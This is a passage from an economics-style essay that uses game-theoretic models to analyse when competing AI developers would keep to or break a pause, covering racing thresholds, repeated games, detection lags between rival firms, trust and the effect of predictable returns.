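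Suppose deploying has a cost of 1 and an even chance of being safe. The leader wins a prize of 6 if it is safe, and both sides lose 10 in a catastrophe. The leader then expects −3 and the follower −5, so each side would rather lead than follow. If both would lose 20 in a catastrophe, they expect −8 and −10, and leading is still better by 2. With the original loss of 10, deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize exceeds 12, but a side that expects its rival to deploy will do so first for any prize above 2. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region".

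Volatility does not appear in either of these thresholds, and Tan uses the model to explain why the United States and China accelerate despite great uncertainty. If the model is right, a race can start without predictable returns. However, Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting for news to later research, so the model cannot show whether predictability would make the race worse.

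It also assumes that the rival is already racing. In the example, both sides get zero if neither deploys, and a side that deploys alone gets −3. Holding back together is therefore an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But with these payoffs, a pause could work if each side believed that the other would keep to it.

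In this model, the winner's share matters much more than the spread of outcomes. If the follower received 40% of the prize, the lower threshold would rise from 2 to 10. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the winnings, along with financial penalties for deploying AI without a safety certificate.

### Borrowing against a forecast

Lenders usually charge less interest on a project whose returns they can forecast, but the developer benefits by less than the difference in rates suggests. Suppose a developer borrows 100 from a lender who needs to get 105 back on average. If the new model is certain to bring in 130, the developer repays 105 and keeps 25.

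Now suppose the model brings in either 60 or 200, with equal chances, so the average is still 130. The lender will recover only 60 if the model does badly, so it must demand 150 if the model does well. This raises the interest rate from 5% to 50%, but the increase only makes up for the loans the developer fails to repay in full. The developer still keeps 25 on average, because it keeps 50 half the time and nothing otherwise.

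Predictability saves the developer money if bankruptcy is costly or if lenders charge extra for risk. If lawyers and a rushed sale of assets would consume 20 in the bad case, the lender recovers only 40 and must demand 170 in the good one. The developer's average profit falls to 15. A reliable forecast would save it 10, which might determine whether it can afford to train the model.

Cheaper borrowing does not necessarily shorten a pause. It helps a developer restart quickly and outspend its rivals, but a developer with predictable future revenue can also borrow to pay its bills while it waits. Heavy debt can make uncertain returns more attractive to a developer's owners. If the developer owes 105, a safe model leaves its owners with 25 after the debt is repaid. A risky model leaves them with 95 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 47.5, because lenders would bear most of the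 loss from the gamble.

### When the same rivals meet again

A developer that breaks a pause may gain at once but lose later, when its rivals respond. Suppose two developers repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which, each round, a developer gets 5 (T) if it continues while the other pauses, 3 (R) if both pause, and 1 (P) if both continue. Each follows a strategy called a grim trigger: it pauses until the other continues, then continues forever. According to *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), John Nash pointed out that patient players could use such threats to sustain cooperation if the game has no last round.

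Let δ be the discount factor, the present value of receiving 1 in the next round. A developer that keeps the pause receives R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − δ). One that breaks it receives T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the pause is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the pause holds only if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.6, keeping the pause is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5.

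A round here is the time rivals take to notice a defection and respond. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the discount factor δ would fall to 0.5 only if a round lasted about seven years, so ordinary impatience is unlikely to break a pause. More competitors make cooperation harder. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, studied firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In their basic model, the δ required to sustain collusion is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five, because adding firms shrinks each firm's share of the joint profit but not the market it could capture by undercutting the others.

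The condition contains no term for the spread of returns. It does depend on whether the payoffs are growing, because growth makes future payoffs count for more. If all the payoffs grow by 20% a round, the effect is the same as multiplying δ by 1.2.

| Stakes, with δ = 0.6 | Value of keeping the pause | Value of breaking it | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 20% a round | 5.77 | 5.92 | No |
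| Stay constant | 7.50 | 6.50 | Yes |
| Grow by 20% a round | 10.71 | 7.57 | Yes |

Research on price-fixing supports this reasoning. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) modelled firms whose expectations of future demand change over the business cycle. The immediate gain from cheating was greatest in booms, but cooperation was hardest in recessions, when firms had less future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices were lower when demand was falling than when it was rising. By analogy, AI developers that expect years of growth have more reason to protect an agreement than developers in a declining industry.

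In Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, by contrast, demand varies at random, so firms can't foresee changes, but they see its current level before they choose their prices. High demand makes cheating more profitable now without changing expected future demand, so the expected punishment stays the same. Firms are therefore most tempted to cheat when demand is unusually high.

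The same thing can happen to a pause. With the payoffs above, a developer would gain 2 by breaking the pause and later lose 3 in present value, so it keeps the pause. Now suppose the stakes in each round are equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 times their normal size, and the developers know which before they choose. In a high-stakes round, the gain from breaking the pause is 3.6, while the expected later loss is still 3. The agreement therefore fails the first time the stakes are high, even though the average stakes have not changed.

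If sudden jumps in returns are what tempt developers to defect, making returns more predictable would stabilise the pause. Rotemberg and Saloner found that firms in their price-fixing model never have an incentive to cheat if demand does not vary and the punishment is large enough. For AI developers, a sudden technical breakthrough or rush of customers could tempt them to break an agreement they had intended to keep. Firms in the model avoid a complete breakdown by settling for less profit in booms, and developers could similarly agree to slow down instead of stopping when the temptation is greatest.

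### Why growth may not protect a pause

Members of a price-fixing cartel still benefit when demand for their product grows, but developers that pause may not. Much of the growth in AI revenue comes from building better models, which they have agreed not to do.

Suppose the payoff from pausing stays at 3 a round, but the payoff from racing grows by 20% a round once a developer breaks the agreement. That developer receives 5, then 1.2, then 1.44 and so on. With δ at 0.6, these payoffs are worth 7.57 today, slightly more than the 7.5 from pausing, so the growth that made the pause safer in the table now makes it fail. At 10% growth, breaking the agreement is worth 6.94, less than pausing, and the pause holds.

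This example is probably too pessimistic if existing models can win new customers during the pause, or if the risk of a disaster lowers the expected value of later profits from racing. Still, predictable growth can make a pause less stable even though it helps sustain a cartel, depending on who receives the gains while the agreement lasts.

A shortage of computing power could also weaken retaliation. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse when firms have little capacity. A firm with no spare capacity cannot flood the market to punish a cheat, so the cheat still earns good profits when demand is high. If weaker punishment raised P from 1 to 2.5 in the original game, the required discount factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and even 20% growth in the stakes would not offset that increase.

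Growing markets also attract new firms. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that existing firms have less to lose from retaliation if a newcomer will soon reduce their profits anyway. Vasconcelos adds that existing firms may have another reason to break an agreement, because a price war makes the market less attractive to the newcomer and so delays its arrival.

Retaliation doesn't deter defection if a single defection wins a permanent lead. Suppose the developer that broke the pause still receives 3 a round after its rival responds, the same as during the pause. It gains 2 in the first round and loses nothing afterwards, so it would defect however much it valued future returns.

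Such a lead may be hard to win in an ordinary market. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, found that a firm can shut out a rival by investing first only under the unrealistic assumptions that demand neither grows nor fluctuates and equipment never wears out. In a growing market, the smaller firm has good reason to expand aggressively to keep the leader from claiming all the future demand. Demand for AI is growing and AI companies' chips age quickly, which suggests that a commercial lead would be temporary. Novy-Marx accepts that a first mover can still benefit if its product becomes more useful as more people use it. Tan's winner-takes-all assumption depends on a stronger possibility, that the leading AI would improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up.

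### A race with a foreseeable end

The threat of punishment can deter a developer from defecting only if there is a later round in which to punish it. Suppose two developers know that their race will last exactly five rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the fifth, so both will keep developing in that round. They will also keep developing in the fourth, since pausing then cannot change what happens in the fifth. The same reasoning, called backward induction, rules out a pause in the first three rounds. Nash reached the same conclusion, according to Friedman and Oprea.

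Now suppose that after every round the race has an 80% chance of continuing. It still lasts five rounds on average, but the developers never know which round is the last. If they care equally about present and future profit, the 80% chance of continuing acts as a discount factor of 0.8, which is well above the required 0.5, so a pause can hold. The average length of the race and the payoffs in each round are the same in both cases, so the pause fails in the first case only because the developers know when the race will end.

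The temptation to defect depends here on how well developers can predict the end of the race, rather than their returns. Scaling laws do not predict when somebody will gain a decisive lead, so developers probably cannot identify the last round precisely enough to reason backwards from it. They may still come to believe that the end is near, and a 50% chance that each round is the last would be enough to break the pause if they discounted the future at all.

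Better information about rivals could cause such a rush. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because each side can see that the other is not close to winning. But near the end, the trailing side would see that it was about to lose and might deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

An uncertain end does not guarantee cooperation either. Friedman and Oprea note that patient players can just as easily end up defecting in every round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that many people in experiments defect even when cooperation is an equilibrium.

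Backward induction also requires the last round to be a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is greatest at the end of the race, the last round may instead be a stag hunt, and then a known end date alone does not cause the pause to unravel.

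## When would two profit-seeking developers keep to a pause?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each round is as dangerous as the one before, but a real pause can reduce the danger because safety research may continue while model capabilities stay fixed. Fudenberg and Koh include this effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and derive an exact condition for two profit-seeking firms to hold back without government restraint. That condition depends on only some properties of the returns to investment.

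### A race against a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is its total progress so far. A firm that pauses keeps its current model and can restart at any time, whereas *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

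A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. During that time the hazard rate is λ, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The less capable firm adds no danger. In the simplest version, λ is the same at any distance above the threshold.

The firms can therefore pace by developing at speed *g*, so that capability and safety rise together and no disaster can occur.

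A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They discount future profit at rate *r*, and development costs them nothing.

### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose the firms are equal and exactly on the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 per unit of time. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at rate g(α − β). A profit that starts at 1 and grows forever at rate *k* has a present value of 1/(r − k), so pacing is worth

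P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profit grows at the full rate, α − β. But a firm collects it only if no disaster has happened yet, so the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Take r = 3, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, these numbers mean a discount rate of 30% a year and a danger from racing of about 6% a year.

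| | α = 2 | α = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit growth if both race | 11% | 15% |
| Value of pacing | 0.400 | 0.435 |
| Value of racing | 0.385 | 0.455 |
| Can pacing last? | Yes | No |

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the two firms give up by pacing. It is 0.5 in the first column and 0.7 in the second, so the danger of 0.6 exceeds it only in the first.

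This comparison leaves out the temptation to race while the other firm paces. At α = 2, racing alone would be worth 0.476 if the rival never reacted, compared with 0.400 from pacing. But the rival sees the change immediately and can start racing too, so the firm that broke the pause gets only 0.385. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. It cannot when joint racing is worth more, because a firm that starts level and races gets at least *R* whatever its rival does.

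The condition does not depend on the discount rate because the punishment is immediate, unlike in the repeated games. If the hazard rises as the firms move further above the threshold, however, patience helps sustain the pause, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers late in a race.

The size of the profits doesn't affect the choice between pacing and racing either, though growth in profits does tempt these firms to race. Doubling every profit doubles the value of both options, since a disaster would destroy twice as much and a firm would gain twice as much by racing.

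More surprisingly, fiercer rivalry makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing together brings the firms less when each one's progress does more damage to the other. At α = 2.4, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the required hazard from 0.7 to 0.45. Pacing is then worth 0.392 and racing 0.370, so a pause that failed at β = 1 can now hold. In the RAND model, by contrast, all of the temptation to race came from rivalry, because a developer could get ahead before its rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on rivals responding immediately, so a delay in noticing a rival's progress would weaken it.

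The condition also determines how much danger such firms would tolerate before pacing became worthwhile. The table gives this threshold as a yearly chance of disaster.

| Yearly profit growth if both race | Safety half as fast as a racing firm | Safety nine-tenths as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 29.3% | 6.7% |

If racing would double their profits every year and safety advances half as fast, the firms keep racing unless the danger is at least 29% a year. That figure is probably too high, because the model assumes that growth never ends and development is free. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would also be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research lowers the threshold a good deal, because the firms then give up less growth by keeping to its pace.

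### Where both racing and pacing can last

A firm may expect its rival to race whatever it does. If it is ahead, it can still remove the danger by pacing, because only the leader's capability matters, but this works only until the rival catches up. While it paces, its own progress adds gα to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts β. If it could pace like this forever, it would earn 1/(r + β − gα). Racing is at least as good when

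λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

When α is 2, this upper cutoff is 1. It and the lower cutoff of 0.5 divide the possible levels of danger into three regions.

| Hazard from racing (λ) | What can last between the two firms |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt, so the firms may end up racing simply because each expects the other to.

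An example from the paper shows why one firm can't escape this by slowing down first. In the example, the danger grows with distance above the threshold, and racing is worth the same as it would be under a constant hazard of 0.9. One firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the threshold. Pacing until its rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. Slowing down is worth less because the firm gets only a short period of safety, then loses its lead and faces the danger anyway. If the rival would also pace after catching up, slowing down would be worth about 0.370, and the leader would choose it.

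Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by keeping to the safety threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down. The short safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead that it loses.

In this model, a full stop is much harder to sustain than pacing. Firms that have already passed the threshold have to stop completely and wait for safety to catch up. Their profits don't grow while they wait, and their existing models remain dangerous. With α at 2 and a constant hazard of 0.6, they are willing to wait only 0.037 units of time, or about four and a half months if a unit is ten years. At a hazard of 0.9, they would wait about 15 months. If safety needs longer than they are willing to wait, both race, so firms that let their models get too far ahead of safety may no longer have any reason to stop.

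### When nobody knows the returns

The firms in this model know α exactly. The following illustration uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to explore what would happen if they did not, but it is not a result from their paper.

Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.6 or 2.4. The two firms must decide once and for all whether to pace or race, and each knows that if it races, the other will too.

| | α = 1.6 | α = 2.4 | Average |
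|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.370 | 0.435 | 0.403 |
| Racing | 0.333 | 0.455 | 0.394 |

If the firms decide without knowing α, they pace, because pacing is worth more on average. If they learn α first, they pace when it is 1.6 and race when it is 2.4. The possible returns and the danger are the same in both cases, so the pause fails half the time only because the firms can forecast their returns, in line with the thesis about predictability.

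But a good forecast can also lead firms to keep to a pause. Suppose α is equally likely to be 2 or 2.6. Racing is then worth 0.442 on average and pacing 0.427, so firms that don't know α race. If they know α, they pace whenever it is 2. Not knowing α helps preserve a pause when the firms' average expectations are modest, but prevents one when their expectations are high.

It is unclear which case fits AI developers. Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low, so more accurate ones would probably have made racing look more attractive. Company leaders may be an exception, because they expected slightly too much progress.

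Very uncertain returns can also encourage a race. Pacing can hold at any known α up to 2.2, so if α is certain to lie between 1.8 and 2.2, learning its exact value doesn't affect whether pacing can hold. But if α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.8, racing is better on average (0.425 against 0.411), even though the average α is still 2. Profit growth compounds, so a racing firm gains more if α is 2.8 than it loses if α is 1.2.

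The illustration also depends on the firms being unable to revisit their decision. In the full model they can change speed at any time, and they would discover α from their own profits as soon as their capabilities rose. They might begin by pacing and then race once they saw α was high. Not knowing future returns would help two developers sign an agreement, but it would help them keep the agreement only if they were still bound by it after they learned more.

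### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Safety advances by itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but real developers can choose how much to spend on it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

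If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes what the paper calls the critical market size. Beyond that point, each firm expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off, but races anyway.

This is the same trap as Tan's "suicide region", but here the cause is too many firms. Suppose the winner gains 10 and every firm loses 10 in a disaster. With a few careful firms, the risk of disaster is 30% and being first is worth 4 on average. If more firms join and cut their spending on safety until the risk is 60%, being first is worth −2, which is still better than the −6 a firm can expect if a rival wins. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda was asked why firms would go on racing and answered, "Because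 other firms are racing."

A government could therefore move firms out of the trap by allowing mergers, without making AGI any less valuable or dangerous.

Limiting computing power is a less reliable remedy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are only a few firms, extra resources may make development safer, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power in such a market could slow the race but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

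Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a publicly funded project that puts safety first could, in some circumstances, give private developers a reason to be more careful. The model also explains why a company might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that also binds its rivals would let it slow down without falling behind.

A voluntary commitment can also help. If one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which slowing down first loses money, because their example assumes a rival that always races. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let rivals adjust to the commitment, so slowing down first can be worthwhile if it changes what rivals do.

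### More than two developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivals would adjust. He models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all of them.

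Gan starts with a scenario in which three developers each use half their computing power for research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition at a level where three self-interested developers would choose this speed, and calculates what would happen in other cases.

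| | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff. They then accept another month of delay if it lowers their total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. Each racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3 points to accept the same delay. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which raises its requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points make up for the better odds of winning the prize that it would give up by waiting.

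Rivalry is the main obstacle to restraint in Gan's model, although it helped in Fudenberg and Koh's. Gan's developers choose their research shares once and cannot punish each other later, so a developer that speeds up gets ahead and stays there. Fudenberg and Koh's firms match any acceleration at once. Together, the two models suggest that rivalry undermines a pause when developers respond slowly to each other and may even support it when they respond quickly. Gan acknowledges that his results could change if developers adjusted their strategies over time.

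A voluntary promise to follow the common rule fails in Gan's model because each developer would gain by speeding up again. If only one of the three kept the promise, the other two would cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. This supports the claim that a first mover can slow its rivals, but the effect is modest.

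Rivals could even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. With three developers, rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than three times the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. Gan's main case is exactly at this threshold, so his figures are weak evidence about how real rivals would react to a small slowdown.

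Spending more on safety cannot replace limiting speed. If all three developers had to raise their safety spending from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the racers would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the developers spent the same share on safety and followed a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed.

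Complete openness would work better in theory. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. They would then slow to the pace set by the common rule, even without the rule. But this works only if developers publish everything immediately, and developers in other countries could use the discoveries too.

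It is uncertain how much each extra developer adds to the pressure. The table assumes that a given research share creates the same total danger regardless of the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may race less hard when there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

### Disagreement about the danger

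In these models, every firm knows how dangerous racing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with α at 2, pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.5. Suppose instead that the firms disagree, and one believes the hazard is 0.8 while the other believes it is 0.4. Their average estimate, 0.6, would be high enough for pacing if both held it. But the less worried firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races. A pause therefore depends on the least worried developer, and a larger industry is more likely to include one that thinks the hazard is low.

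Shared uncertainty, by contrast, can sustain a pause. If both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, racing is worth 0.394 on average and they keep to the pause. If they then learn from research that it is 0.2, racing is worth 0.455 and the pause ends. Perhaps a good agreement should end when the danger turns out to be small, but the developers' cutoff still ignores the harm to everyone else.

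Gan's results also depend on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of the main case's 75%, racing developers will delay another month for a risk reduction of 1.7 percentage points instead of 8.3. Competition for the prize then accounts for about 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from about 65%. The rest arises because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others. Below a risk of about 12%, no strength of competition makes three developers choose the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%, though these estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

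### A rival outside the agreement

A pause need not fail as soon as one developer refuses to join. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races at full speed while the leader slows down, and both pace themselves once they are level. Whether the pause holds depends on how long the leader has before the follower catches up, and whether the follower actually slows down when it does.

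Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that if a leading country stopped AI development completely, a foreign rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. At first, the rival would get about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source would run out as the gap closed. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months.

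It is therefore harder for a leader to pause alone when its rival is close behind. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, the temptation to race is greatest when neither has a clear lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace even when they are exactly level, but again only because each can respond to the other immediately.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In Gan's main case, it can stay ahead indefinitely by using about 0.9% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. Its lead still shrinks, so it would have less time to react if it later stopped altogether.

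Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk reduces its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when its models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up at a high level of capability, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

The benefit of having the follower join a pause depends on when the danger ends. If it ends for everyone once the first country finishes safely, the global risk is 80% when both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. The follower's cooperation adds little to a 12-month pause and helps mainly by allowing a longer one. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. But if the follower remains dangerous until it finishes its own development,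 a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

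## How does hidden progress affect a pause?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing can last because each firm sees its rival speed up and responds immediately. Real developers work on a model for months before outsiders see it, so rivals may learn of a defection late. This delay, called the detection lag, can cause the collapse of a pause that would otherwise hold.

### The longest lag a pause can survive

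In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm keep its new capabilities hidden for a fixed time *L* before deploying them. The capabilities earn profit, create danger and become visible to the rival only once they are deployed. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces at speed *g* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival reacts. Since both then race at the same top speed, the rival never closes the gap.

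With a constant hazard, breaking the pause in this way is worth

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. With no lag, this equals 1/b, the value of racing against a rival that responds immediately. As the lag grows, it rises towards 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. The pause can hold as long as B(L) is no larger than the value of pacing.

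In the earlier example (r = 3, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.6) with α = 2, pacing and breaking the pause are worth the same at a lag of 0.088 units of time. The table gives this limit for several values of α and converts it to months, assuming one unit is ten years.

| α | Yearly profit growth if both race | Longest lag (units) | Longest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6% | 0.324 | 39 |
| 1.8 | 8% | 0.190 | 23 |
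| 2.0 | 11% | 0.088 | 11 |
| 2.1 | 12% | 0.043 | 5 |
| 2.2 | 13% | 0 | 0 |

Rivals therefore have to detect a defection sooner when returns are higher. Raising α from 1.8 to 2 cuts the time they have by more than half. The firms know α exactly in every row, so this effect comes from the growth of returns, not their predictability.

Once there is a lag, the firms' patience matters again. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the limit at α = 2 from 11 months to about 26, because the firms care more about the long race that would follow a defection.

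The limits also shrink if everything happens faster. If racing would double profits every year and the other rates rose in proportion, the 11-month limit would fall to about six weeks. Even the most patient firms the model allows would tolerate a lag of only about seven months.

Detection speed matters only at intermediate hazard levels. With α at 2, no pause lasts if the hazard is below 0.5, even when rivals can see all of each other's progress. If the hazard is 1 or more, a pause can last however long detection takes, because a firm that raced in secret would lose more from the added hazard than it would gain from its lead.

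### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped. After stopping, they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

Each firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its profit with the hazard rate. If its rival has already stopped, the firm continues while the first rate is higher and stops once the hazard rate equals it.

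This rule also limits how far two active firms can go. A firm that is level with its rival and wrongly believes the rival is about to stop will overestimate the profit from continuing. The ceiling is the level of technology at which even this firm would stop. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, no equilibrium goes past the ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The firms also continue at least to the point where a monopolist would stop.

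Full visibility makes the race end, but the ceiling can still be dangerous, and rivalry can raise it. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's technology raises the value of its prize at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after 1.0 unit of time, when the hazard reaches 0.3. If better technology also wins a larger share of the market, each firm can gain at a rate of 0.8 by pulling ahead, and they don't stop until 3.5 units, when the hazard reaches 0.8.

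Suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the rival takes the first firm's customers and keeps creating danger. If the news is slow enough to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

In another example from the paper, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, which means a 63% chance of disaster each year if the unit is one year. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current yearly profit, and stopping together is worth 10 times that profit. Stopping first is worthwhile unless the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Stopping together is so valuable that even a 6% chance of the news arriving before a disaster justifies stopping first.

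With faster news, the firms in this example always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, which causes a delay. The delay is roughly proportional to the detection lag, so faster news shortens it.

### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

That example assumes each firm is sure its rival would stop once it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for rivals that never stop, whatever they see. A real developer might behave this way if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

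Two firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The table shows how much trust each option requires in the same example, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Average time before a firm learns its rival has stopped | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
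| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

At a two-year lag, if trust is below 8.7%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. From 8.7% to 17.4%, they can stop on an agreed date, but they can also race forever because neither will stop first. Above 17.4%, a firm would gain by stopping first if its rival seemed likely to race forever, so endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows.

An agreed date for stopping is harder to keep when firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, because a firm then loses less by breaking the agreement. It can continue past the date, wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. If the rival is willing to stop, waiting has a payoff of 4.6 when proof takes three years on average and 8.1 when it takes six months. Stopping on the agreed date has a payoff of 10 but leaves the firm exposed if the rival never stops, so waiting becomes more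 attractive as proof arrives faster.

Faster news also makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. If each firm's trust is 8.3%, the two could stop on an agreed date if news took three years to arrive, but not if it took two. Stopping first would become worthwhile for one firm only if the delay fell to about six months.

The required trust is this low only because the danger is extreme. With a hazard of 0.6, or about 45% a year, and a two-year lag, the required trust rises to 45% for stopping together and 38% for stopping first. Developers that think the danger is lower than this would need more trust.

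Most proposed AI pauses are also reversible. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms able to resume development could threaten to do so. Such threats might support an earlier stop than their model allows, or a race beyond the ceiling.

### Can rivals infer cheating from results?

Firms can sometimes detect a defection without seeing it. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats or demand is weak. Members start a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, then return to cooperation after a fixed time. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars, because members would cheat if low prices went unpunished.

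Suppose AI developers watch each other's results in a similar way. On some measure of progress, a rival that keeps the pause scores an average of 0, and one that breaks it scores an average of 10. Chance moves each score up or down, and the developers end the pause for good if a score exceeds 5. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier repeated game, in which a pause with perfect monitoring needs a discount factor of at least 0.5.

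| Typical random error in a score | Chance of catching a cheat each round | Chance of a false alarm each round | Discount factor needed | Average rounds before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 31% | 0.93 | 3 |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 0.66 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.52 | 44 |

Predictability helps a pause hold when progress is hidden. Developers who know what progress to expect from a rival that is keeping its promise catch more cheats and punish fewer innocent rivals. This counts against the thesis that predictable returns destabilise a pause, because the regularity that lets a developer forecast its gain from defecting also helps its rivals detect the defection.

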